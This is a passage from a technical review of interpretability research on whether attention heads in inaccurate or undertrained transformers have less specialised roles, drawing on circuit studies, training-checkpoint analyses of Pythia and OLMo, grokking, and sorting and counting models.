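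Several supporting heads also have describable roles. Head 1.4 has to attend to "size" over "load", although both follow a ":param" in the docstring. Head 0.4 makes this possible by spreading its attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens. The weight on each token shrinks as the text gets longer, so it works as a measure of position. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two arguments, head 1.4's attention shifted accordingly.

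Head 0.5 shows that a head can have a high importance score without being specific to the task. Patching it changed the logit difference by up to 1.1, more than twice the model's average lead for the right answer. But when Heimersheim and Janiak forced it to attend only to the current token throughout the prompt, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. Almost all the head does is convert each token's vector into a form that later heads use, and many other tasks would also depend on that conversion.

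To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they kept eight heads (the five in the list plus 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2) and gave all other heads outputs from corrupted prompts:

| Heads left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 17% |
| The eight-head circuit | 42% |
| The circuit and head 1.0 | 48% |
| The circuit and heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All heads | 56% |
| All heads except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

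Heimersheim and Janiak cautiously write that the circuit recovers up to half of the model's performance. Measured as accuracy above chance, it recovers 25 of 39 percentage points. It also explains the model's successes better than its failures. When Zhang and colleagues retested it in 2026 with mean ablation, it matched 77% of the model's right choices but only 36% of its wrong ones.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to weak models. Removing two heads raised accuracy by 16 points, which eliminated more than a third of the errors. In those cases the model had a mechanism for the task, but other heads outweighed it. Head 2.2 reminded Heimersheim and Janiak of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, although they did not investigate it further.

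### Perfect accuracy with two heads

A model trained only on its task is easier to understand fully. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces IOI to lists of three names. After "John Mary John", the model should answer "Mary", and after "John Mary Mary", it should answer "John". Six names give 60 possible lists. The models have a residual stream of eight dimensions and no MLPs or normalisation.

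Without any attention, a model can only give each of the six names a probability of about one sixth. A one-layer model with one head gives about half to each of the two names in the list, only one of which is correct. With two heads, it is right every time. Adhikari gave each of the two heads half the dimensions of the single head, so both models have the same number of parameters, and parameter count does not explain why the one-head model fails.

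The one-head model fails the task, but its head has a clear function, which is some evidence against the idea that inaccurate models have vague components. The head attends almost evenly across the list and raises the logit of each name it attends to. It therefore copies the names in the prompt, which narrows six candidates down to two. The task also requires working out which name occurs twice, and Adhikari argues that one head cannot do both.

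In the two-head model, the heads divide the work. One attends to the first two names and adds both of them to the output. The other attends to the third name and to whichever earlier name differs from it, and it writes roughly the difference between the right name and the wrong one. Adhikari calls these roles additive and contrastive. If *r* and *w* are the vectors for the right and the wrong name, the sum is

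$$(r + w) + (r - w) = 2r$$

so the wrong name cancels out. The cancellation is only approximate in the trained model, since the contrastive head's output also points partly towards the right name and towards the sum.

Adhikari inferred these roles from the heads' outputs and did not ablate the heads one at a time. The model has only one layer and nothing rescales the residual stream, so each head's output reaches the logits unchanged, and zeroing a head would remove exactly the contribution Adhikari measured. In most models, the outputs alone would be weak evidence. Adhikari also gave all the names the same averaged vector, so that the heads could use only positions. The additive head's attention stayed the same, while the contrastive head attended mostly to the third name.

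When Adhikari trained the two-head model without any information about token positions, its accuracy fell to about 70% and its heads became less distinct, with similar attention patterns focused mainly on the right name. This could mean that accuracy depends on the heads dividing the work. But accuracy and division of labour both need position information, so the heads' similarity may be another effect of removing it and not the cause of the errors.

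Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. At the third name, the first layer's head attends more to the earlier name that differs from it. At the end of the list, the second layer's head attends mainly to the third name's position and reads the first head's output there. To test how the second head uses that output, Adhikari subtracted it from the head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100 points for queries (leaving about 0 of 60 lists correct), 93 for values (4 correct) and 27 for keys (44 correct). The paper's abstract attributes the cooperation between the heads mainly to queries and keys, but the drop was much larger for values than for keys. Guessing between the two names would get 30 lists right, so without its usual queries or values the second head favours the wrong name.

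Adhikari suggests that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small may be more complicated than the task requires because the model also has to do many other things. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because GPT-2 small has to find names in sentences of varying structure, while every name in Adhikari's task has a fixed position. Every training batch also contained all 60 lists, so perfect accuracy does not show that the model could handle a list it was not trained on.

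### Counting heads: separation accuracy and learned accuracy

Adhikari's two heads work only in combination, but heads can also do the same job in parallel. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, looked for both arrangements in one-layer models without MLPs. Their task, Count01, presents a shuffled string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. The model should ignore the 2s, output 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, then mark the end of the sequence. Training strings contained at most 100 of each digit, and test strings contained 151 to 200 each of 0s and 1s. A model with 16 heads almost always reached nearly perfect accuracy on the test strings.

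A single head can solve the counting part. If it attends only to 0s and 1s, its output is

$$O = \frac{a_0 n_0 v_0 + a_1 n_1 v_1}{a_0 n_0 + a_1 n_1}$$

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of 0s and 1s, *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the vectors that the head copies from them, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the relative attention weights of a single 0 and a single 1. The output lies on the line between the two vectors, and its place on the line depends on the proportion of 1s. The next layer only has to check on which side of a fixed point it lies.

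Zsámboki and colleagues scored heads in two ways. For **learned accuracy**, they set all other heads to zero and used the model's own final layer to compute the answer. For **separation accuracy**, they instead fitted a new linear classifier to the head's output, to test whether that output contains the answer.

About half of the heads had a separation accuracy above 98%, about 40% were close to guessing, and a few were in between. Yet every head except one had a learned accuracy of 50%, so the model nearly always does no better than chance with a single head, even one that solves the counting problem almost perfectly. Groups of three or four heads are enough for almost perfect separation accuracy, but perfect learned accuracy takes all 16.

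The reason is that each head's contribution is biased towards one answer. Suppose a head raises the logit of 4 relative to 5 by 3 when there are more 1s, and by 1 when there are not. It distinguishes the two cases perfectly, but on its own it always produces 4. A second head that contributes −1 and −3 in the same cases always produces 5. Together they give +2 and −2, which is right in both cases. Zsámboki and colleagues trace these biases to the other part of the task. The same outputs must also make the end marker the most likely token once the model has given its answer, and the final layer balances the two requirements across heads.

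They conclude that the heads work as an ensemble on counting, with each trying the whole problem, and cooperate only on the format of the answer. If the heads had split the counting problem, pairs should have had much higher separation accuracy than single heads, but they rarely did. An ablation study that measured only the model's accuracy would not reveal this, because perfect accuracy requires all the heads, including those that cannot count.

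The failed heads differ from the successful ones mainly in where they attend. Successful heads give 0s and 1s about equal weight, and 2s less than a tenth as much. One failed head gave each 0 about 4,900 times as much weight as each 1. By the formula above, its output on any test string would lie less than 0.03% of the way from *v*₀ to *v*₁, so its outputs for different strings would be almost identical. Another failed head gave the 2s more weight than the 0s, which added noise. When Zsámboki and colleagues manually removed all attention to 2s and set the ratio between the weights on 0s and 1s to any value from 0.1 to 10, all heads separated the strings almost perfectly.

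During training, less accurate checkpoints tended to have worse heads. The researchers averaged the heads' separation accuracies at checkpoints from four runs, weighting each head by how strongly the final layer used it. This average had a correlation of 0.72 with the model's accuracy, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The average measures how well the heads do one shared job, not how distinct their jobs are.

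### A head's role on other text

The models of Adhikari and Zsámboki and colleagues were trained only on their task, so their heads have no role outside it. The docstring model learned from 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python code, and docstrings are a small part of what its heads do. A later analysis of head 1.4 covered 5,000 prompts from the training data and about 5 million attention patterns, each from a single position. The head most often attended to the last few tokens. In many other cases it was inactive or followed a pattern that the researchers could not classify automatically. At some kinds of line break, about 87% of the patterns could not be classified automatically.

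The researchers then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours and disabled the head at the one position where it mattered, by forcing it to attend only to the start of the text:

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Accuracy with the head | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to what followed an earlier copy of the token (induction) | 93% | 25% |
| Attends from an indented line break to one with a larger indent | 100% | 4% |
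| Attends to the previous token | 100% | 80% |

In the last case the average probability of the right token also fell, from 0.87 to 0.40. Head 1.4 thus has at least three functions that affect the output. With the head intact, the model is almost always right on these prompts, although it relies on the same head for the altered docstring prompts and gets 44% of those wrong. Having several functions evidently did not stop the head from doing each of them well, at least on easy prompts.

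Heads with several functions also occur in larger models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head does across a large and varied body of text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Earlier work had found that one head in this model helps track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so they are probably distinct functions. This description was still incomplete, because when the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which they had not predicted from the examples.

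A narrow task can also make a head's role look narrower than it is. Another head in Haiku 3.5 selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. In every case Luger and colleagues examined, the head copied something the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. They suspect that this is one general function, but they checked only a handful of examples and could not state the function precisely enough to test it.

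In a weak model, a head's label from a narrow task is therefore provisional. The argument movers 3.0 and 3.6 may do something more general than move arguments, and a head like 2.2, which seems vague or harmful on docstrings, may have a clear function on other text.

### Whether small size crowds functions together

The researchers who followed up on head 1.4 believe that it has several functions because sharing a head saves parameters. If so, smaller models should have more functions per head, which might cause mistakes, although functions can share a head without interfering with each other. Luger and colleagues point out that a single neuron in an MLP can write in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write each function's result in a different direction. They did not determine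 whether their line-width head does this for its three functions.

Small size forces some harmful side effects. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with four heads, an MLP and 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so a table of how strongly each current token directly promotes each next token would have 4,096², or 16.8 million, entries. Instead of storing this table, the model computes each entry as the dot product of two vectors, one for the current token and one for the next. Each vector has only 256 numbers, the width of the residual stream. Together, the vectors contain 2.1 million adjustable numbers, too few to set all 16.8 million connections independently.

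Some connections are therefore wrong. The token "IN" most strongly promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner, Wu and Batson use the term "interference weights" for useless or harmful connections that exist because many connections share a narrow stream. The "keep … in bay" mistake that Elhage and colleagues described is similar.

The model still works because most of these connections hardly matter. The researchers estimated how much each connection affects the model's predictions and how much removing it changes the loss. The effect of the "utions" connection was about a thousand times smaller than that of the strongest useful connections from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared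 with a training loss of about 3.33.

In one of their examples, the model gives the right answer even though each of its parts favours a wrong one. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", it correctly predicts "E". The direct path from the current token favours "Mrs", the attention heads favour "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three. With slightly different scores, the same parts would produce an error.

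This study supports the idea that a narrow stream causes errors, but it does not show that small models have less specialised heads. Turner and colleagues examined only one model size, so they could not compare wide and narrow streams. They remark that the four heads probably have several functions each, but did not test this.

Making a tiny model smaller can change how many layers it relies on, and does not simply make its heads less specialised. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to sort lists of 16 numbers, a task that needs only one attention layer. Some models sorted perfectly without their second attention layer, while others failed completely without it. When the residual stream had 32 entries, every model used both layers, and when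 it had 80, none did. A larger range of numbers, which makes the task harder, also led more models to use both.

In the models that used both layers, the layers did partly different work. The first layer could usually find the next number by itself when that number was only one higher than the current one, and the second layer found it when the gap was larger. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that training brings the second layer into use when the task is hard relative to the model's capacity. The layers divided the work more when capacity was short, although all the models reached perfect accuracy on lists of the training length.

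Two heads in the same layer can also divide a sorting task in more than one way. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found models in which each head handled its own range of numbers. In others, one head did most of the copying and the other made small corrections by suppressing copies. Both are forms of specialisation, but ablation would make the correcting head look much less important than the copying head.

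Narrow models may also fail because training does not find a solution that would fit in them. Zsámboki and colleagues wrote out weights that let a single head solve Count01 in a residual stream with one entry. They then trained models with a single head of the smallest possible size. The share of heads that reached a separation accuracy of 98% was 74% with 32 entries in the stream, 22% with four, and 0.6% with one. The three-layer relative of the docstring model may be a similar case. The docstring circuit seems to need only three layers, but the three-layer model could not do the task. Nanda thought it might have had too little data or too narrow a stream. Three-layer models with MLPs could do the task.

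In other cases a head's function is clear, but it attends to too few digits. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) attributes a small multiplication model's low accuracy to attention that covers only three consecutive digits of one of the numbers, when a chain of carries requires at least four. This explanation is based on the attention pattern, so it is a hypothesis about the cause.

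### What one dissected model can establish

Studies of single models show that heads can be specialised even when a model's accuracy is low. The docstring model is wrong on 44% of prompts, but its heads have functions that researchers can name, locate and disrupt. A head in Adhikari's one-head model has a specific function even though the model only guesses between two names.

They cannot show how often this happens. Heimersheim and Janiak looked for a task on which their model did comparatively well, and such a task is more likely to have a clean circuit than one chosen at random. Comparing the docstring model with the perfect ones also cannot isolate the effect of accuracy, because the models differ in size, training data, task and scoring too. Any of these differences might explain the docstring model's weak preference for the right argument.

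More than one description may fit even a single model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerates all candidate explanations for very small MLPs that compute logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

A second model with the same accuracy may also work differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from each other only in their training seed. All six are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on IOI. The smallest set of heads that met the paper's threshold for carrying the task had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others.

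The sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues are the clearest example of how studying a single model can mislead. The researchers varied only the random starting weights and kept the order of the training data fixed. In one setting, 26% of 100 models came to depend on both attention layers and the rest on only one. Increasing the standard deviation of the second layer's starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013 raised this share to 100%. All the models sorted 16 numbers perfectly, but only those that used both layers could sort much longer lists. The others also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, which are very rare in random training data. A researcher who dissected just one of the 100 models would have had a 74% chance of concluding that the second attention layer has no function in sorting.

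## Models followed through training and across sizes

Following one model through training avoids some of the problems of comparing separate models, because the architecture, data and random starting weights stay the same and only the amount of training changes. It also gives researchers many inaccurate models to study, since every language model starts out guessing. If inaccurate models have vague components, the heads should lack clear roles at early checkpoints and acquire them as accuracy rises.

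### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens, so the full run covers 300 billion. They measured performance in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and looked for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion.

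| Task | Example prompt | Preferred continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" |

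They used the logit difference for the first two tasks. The other two have many acceptable answers, so for those they subtracted the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones.

At each checkpoint they scored the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, with an initial search range of up to 5% of all edges. They then tested the heads in the circuit for induction, succession, copy suppression and name moving, and summed the scores for each function to get a curve for each type of head over training.

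The heads appeared with or just before the abilities they support. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy suppression heads formed in the same period, though at varying speeds. These heads make IOI harder in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. When they act in Pythia, the model already strongly predicts both names, and they lower the prediction for the name that has occurred more often, which is the wrong one.

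All models except Pythia-70m ended training with about the same performance. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that when the heads form determines how fast a model learns, since the heads did not form any earlier in larger models.

The close match in timing may partly come from the method. The curves count only heads in the circuit, and before a model can do the task, the search has hardly any performance to preserve, so it could easily miss a head that already had its later function. The curve would then jump when the ability appeared, even if the head had formed earlier. This is less of a worry for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues found similar timing without first searching for a circuit.

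### Heads that change roles

In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that function towards the end of training, while head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady. Tigges and colleagues think that self-repair, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, may have contributed, but they did not test this.

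They did test whether the model still solved IOI in the same way. They first traced the circuit at the end of training, then measured three of its links at earlier checkpoints:

1. from the name movers and copy suppression heads to the logits
2. from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers
3. from the induction and duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads

For each link, they used path patching to compare the effect of the expected type of head with the effect of all heads that could influence the same target. For example, if all the heads before the name movers had a combined effect of 2 logits through the name movers, and the S-inhibition heads accounted for 1.4 of this, the second link would score 70%. The first link scored above 70% and the others generally above 50%. None of the scores shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The larger models had the same links,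 although Pythia-160m, unlike the others, had no duplicate token heads in its circuit.

The researchers reclassified the heads at every checkpoint, so these scores describe how the roles were divided at each point, not how a fixed set of heads behaved. The roles lasted longer than any one head performed them. That still counts as specialisation, but a head's label may be valid only for the checkpoint at which the head was tested.

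*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports similar turnover in Pythia models on subject-verb agreement. Early in the training of the 1-billion-parameter model, two of its 128 heads, 15.7 and 15.2, carried almost all the information about the subject's number to the verb. Head 13.7 later took over much of this role. No model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after performance had stabilised.

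Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads at ten checkpoints each in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Each prompt was a string of random tokens that contained a pair A B once and ended with A. A head passed if it attended to the right earlier token at least 50 times as strongly as to an average other position. In all three models, the first heads to pass overlapped little with those that passed at the end of training (Jaccard index of about 0.3).

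This index does not distinguish between different histories. In OLMo 1B, no head dropped out, so a single early induction head must have become a group of three. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less. Xu also ablated heads that had lost the induction pattern. Those that had come to attend to the first token no longer mattered. Those that had become duplicate token heads still did, because finding an earlier copy of a token is part of induction, but a search for the induction pattern alone would have missed them.

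In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token, the usual sign of an inactive head, rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion training tokens and ended at 81%. This may be because heads learn to act only on the kinds of text they are useful for. If so, heads in this model became more selective long after the induction heads had formed.

### How far the Pythia result reaches

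Tigges and colleagues give good evidence that models able to do IOI keep using the same algorithm, but their evidence doesn't cover the heads of models that fail at the task. They left Pythia-70m out of this analysis because it never learned IOI, and they tested the other models only at checkpoints where every type of head was already in the circuit. If a model reaches that point by 8 billion tokens, the excluded checkpoints cover less than 3% of its training, but they are the ones at which it is bad at IOI. The researchers call circuits from early checkpoints that perform poorly "generally not meaningful".

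Pythia-70m remained in a comparison of which components belonged to each circuit over time. Its circuits and those of Pythia-160m changed more abruptly than those of larger models. This could mean that components in small models have less stable roles. But part of the difference may arise because small models also have small circuits, where replacing one component lowers the Jaccard index more. Replacing one component in a circuit of 10 gives an index of 9/11, or 0.82, while replacing one in a circuit of 40 gives 0.95.

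Three other studies do examine weak models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studies the smallest, Pythia-14M, which has a fifth of Pythia-70m's parameters. The paper follows several copies trained from different random seeds. Previous token heads, a familiar type of attention head, emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in all of them, although this evidence consists of attention patterns.

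*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) follows OLMo-2 1B, which never learns the task, through six checkpoints from 21 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. The prompts used either two labels twice each or four labels once each. The model can succeed on the first kind by copying a repeated label, but on the second it has to retrieve the label that goes with the right class. At every checkpoint, the model gave a repeated label its highest score. At the first checkpoint, that label led by 0.11, but it trailed by 1.96 when the researchers knocked out 16 duplicate token heads, so those heads already had a strong effect.

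On the prompts without repetition, OLMo-2 1B failed at every checkpoint, while the 7-billion-parameter version had learned to retrieve labels with 67% accuracy by 630 billion training tokens. The smaller model therefore resembles the chain model from the discussion of 55% accuracy, because one step works but a later one is missing. The working step may even interfere. Knocking out the trained 1B model's duplicate token heads raised the share of these prompts it answered with a label from 0.17 to 0.73, though the label was not necessarily correct.

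The third case is OLMo 1B on the random-token prompts described above. Xu (2026) reports in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* that the finished model has three heads with a sharp induction pattern, which attend very strongly to the right token, but answers only 1% of these prompts correctly. Ablating five heads in the first layer reduced the number of right answers from 20 in 2,000 to 5. Accuracy changed very little, but the right token's average logit fell from 2.56 to 0.99, about 2.7 standard deviations more than for random sets of five heads from the same layer. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only five random sets. The first-layer heads may also do general work that many tasks need.

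### Circuit size and model size

Larger Pythia models tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of components in each model's circuits over all checkpoints and correlated it with model size. The correlation was 0.90 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, and 0.60 for gendered pronouns. The Pythia family has six sizes in the range they studied, and with six data points a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result would be significant.

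They interpret the trend as a diffusion of roles, in which more heads share the same role as models grow, and each head does not necessarily become more specialised. One would expect the opposite if small models had the vaguer heads. But larger models also have more heads available. Pythia-70m has 48 and Pythia-2.8B has 1,024, so a circuit could grow many times larger and still use a smaller share of the heads. The number of components in a circuit also does not show how distinct their functions are.

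### A mechanism that forms before accuracy rises

A model's accuracy and the mechanism behind it can develop at quite different times. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. The main model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

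The finished model adds numbers by rotation, as on a clock with 113 hours. It represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies, and combines them with identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b, \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi k a}{113}$$

where θ with the subscript *a* is the angle that represents the number *a* at frequency *k*, and likewise for *b*.

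The model then gives each candidate answer *c* a logit of approximately

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where *k* runs over the five frequencies and the α's are fixed weights. All five waves peak together at the right answer, and elsewhere they largely cancel out. This formula explains 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the model to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

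Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to build two measures for earlier checkpoints. **Restricted loss** is the model's loss when they keep only the waves that the rotation mechanism uses. It falls as the mechanism becomes able to solve the task alone. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only the five frequencies. Memorised answers are spread thinly over all frequencies, so the removal barely raises the loss of a model that has memorised the pairs, but it raises the loss of a model that relies on rotation much more.

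| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle period, the model's performance hardly changes, but it increasingly handles the training pairs by rotation. It still fails on new pairs. The last period is mostly cleanup, in which weight decay, a training penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy rises suddenly in this period, after the rotation mechanism has formed.

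The faint-signal model from the discussion of 55% accuracy helps explain why accuracy can rise suddenly. Suppose the rotation mechanism raises the right answer's logit by a fixed amount, and the memorised material adds random noise on pairs the model has not seen. With 113 possible answers, a signal equal to one standard deviation of the noise gives the right answer only about 8% of the time. If the noise falls to a fifth of that size, accuracy rises to about 99%, though the signal has not changed. This is a simplification, because the real mechanism also kept improving during the cleanup, but it shows how a model can be almost always wrong even when it contains a working mechanism.

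As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. This doesn't work for a model that never learns its task, because it has no finished mechanism. Even at an early checkpoint of a successful model, a poor score means only that the final mechanism is absent or incomplete, and the model might be using a different one. These particular measures also track frequencies across the whole network, so they don't show when each attention head acquired its role.

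### How heads become different from one another

A more general measure works without knowing the mechanism in advance. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate how precisely training has set the weights of each head. They hold the rest of the model fixed and consider all nearby settings of one head's weights. Let vol(ε) be the volume of those settings that change the loss by less than ε. The refined local learning coefficient of the head is

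$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}$$

Suppose a head had ten weights, and the loss rose with the square of any change in four of them and did not depend on the other six. Halving ε shrinks the allowed range of each of the four by a factor of √2, so the volume falls by a factor of 4 and λ is 2. If the loss depended on all ten weights in this way, λ would be 5. A higher coefficient means specifying the head takes more information. For real heads the researchers cannot compute the volume, so they estimate λ from how much the loss rises when they randomly perturb the head's weights.

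They applied this to a two-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on ordinary text. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering method sorted the curves into groups that matched the head types the researchers had assigned separately, such as previous token heads and induction heads. In the second layer, induction heads and a head that matches brackets ended with low coefficients, because a simple rule describes what they do. Heads that had memorised many common word sequences ended with high coefficients.

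A second version of the measure computes the loss on different text. Two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, had nearly identical coefficients on the training data, but 1.6 had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. When the researchers ablated each head, the predictions that worsened most without 1.6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without 1.7. This is consistent with 1.6 partly specialising in code.

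This is some of the better evidence that undertrained models have less differentiated heads, but it is not conclusive. The coefficient measures complexity, and two heads can be equally complex while doing different things, as with heads 1.6 and 1.7. The theory behind the estimate also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely mid-training. The researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values. The results describe how heads change during training, so they do not show that a fully trained but inaccurate model would also have less differentiated heads.

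### Reorganisation that accuracy does not reveal

List-sorting transformers show that heads may continue to differentiate after a model has learned its task. The main model in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* has one layer and two heads, and sorts lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. It learned quickly during the first hundred steps, at which point both heads copied numbers from overlapping ranges. Later, each head copied numbers from its own separate ranges.

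The loss fell when the heads split the numbers between them, so the split improved the model's predictions. The local learning coefficient of the whole model also fell, which means the divided version was simpler than the overlapping one. The heads still split the numbers when Urdshals and Urdshals removed weight decay, although less cleanly. The model learned most of its task with overlapping heads and became more specialised afterwards.

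The heads developed a different arrangement when the numbers in the training lists were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 between neighbours in a sorted list, compared with 4.7 in the main experiment. The heads again began to divide the numbers between them, but one head's share kept shrinking until it stopped copying and began to suppress copies across the whole range. Replacing this head's output with its average did not change accuracy and raised the loss only slightly, because the head only made the model a little more confident in answers that were already right. Tracking accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed what the head did or when its function changed.

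The type of specialisation depended more on the data than on how well the model sorted. Among lists with similar average gaps, very uniform gaps led the model to switch one head off, more varied gaps led to copy suppression, and still more varied gaps led to split ranges between the heads. Further training on the lists with small gaps changed a model from split ranges to copy suppression, but training on the original lists did not reverse the change.

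A variant without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers use, learned more slowly. Weight decay simplified its attention matrices while it was still only 20% accurate, but the heads only later specialised clearly, splitting the numbers between them. In this case, simpler matrices alone did not show that the heads had divided the work usefully.

### Order in time and cause

Checkpoints can show that one thing happened before another, and so rule out some explanations. If a model can do a task before it has any induction heads, it didn't need them to learn the task. How precisely checkpoints show the order of events depends on how closely they are spaced. In Xu's study of when circuits form, Pythia 1B has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. Several types of head first appear at the 6.3 billion checkpoint, but they may have formed one after another between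 the two checkpoints.

The order also depends on how researchers decide when a head has formed. Xu's paper on closure-validated circuits took heads with a known attention pattern at the end of training and ablated them at earlier checkpoints. In OLMo 1B, ablating the heads that would later attend to the first token already affected accuracy after 2 billion tokens of training, when they showed no sign of that pattern. In Pythia 1B, the previous token heads had a sharp pattern after 1 billion tokens, but ablating them did not reduce accuracy.

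Xu concludes that attention pattern and function are separate, and that neither reliably comes first. The Pythia case may have a simple explanation. Induction heads, which use the output of previous token heads, had probably not formed yet at 1 billion tokens, so nothing used that output. The OLMo case is harder to interpret because ablation showed that the heads mattered early on, but not that they already had their later role. Heads often change roles, so these might have been doing something else at that point.

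A head that forms just before an ability appears may not be its cause. Many parts of a model improve at the same time, and any of them could be responsible. Ablating the head in the finished model shows that the model now depends on it, but the model might have learned the task another way if the head had never formed.

Experiments that change the training process give stronger evidence. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that each key could include information about the previous token. This allows a single layer to perform induction, which normally requires two. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the modular addition models, Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and that grokking did not occur without weight decay or other regularisation.

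Barez and colleagues describe Varma and colleagues' (2023) explanation of grokking, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that weight decay favours. The explanation correctly predicted that some networks would lose their ability to generalise after further training on less data, and that others would settle at a middling test accuracy. Networks that settle there could be inaccurate because two working circuits are evenly matched, rather than because either circuit is poorly defined.

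All these experiments change whether or when a mechanism forms. To find out whether vague roles cause low accuracy, researchers would need to make heads less distinct without removing anything else the task requires. Removing position information from Adhikari's two-head model, for example, made the heads less distinct but also removed information the task requires.

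## Models that solve a task compared with models that fail it

Researchers can also look for the cause of errors by comparing a model that solves a task with one that fails it. The comparison is most informative when the two models share an architecture and a training set, because few other differences could then explain the gap in accuracy. If vague components cause errors, the failing model should have roughly the same components as the successful one, but with less distinct functions. It might instead lack a component, or have working components whose output never determines the answer.

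### Storing and retrieving partial products

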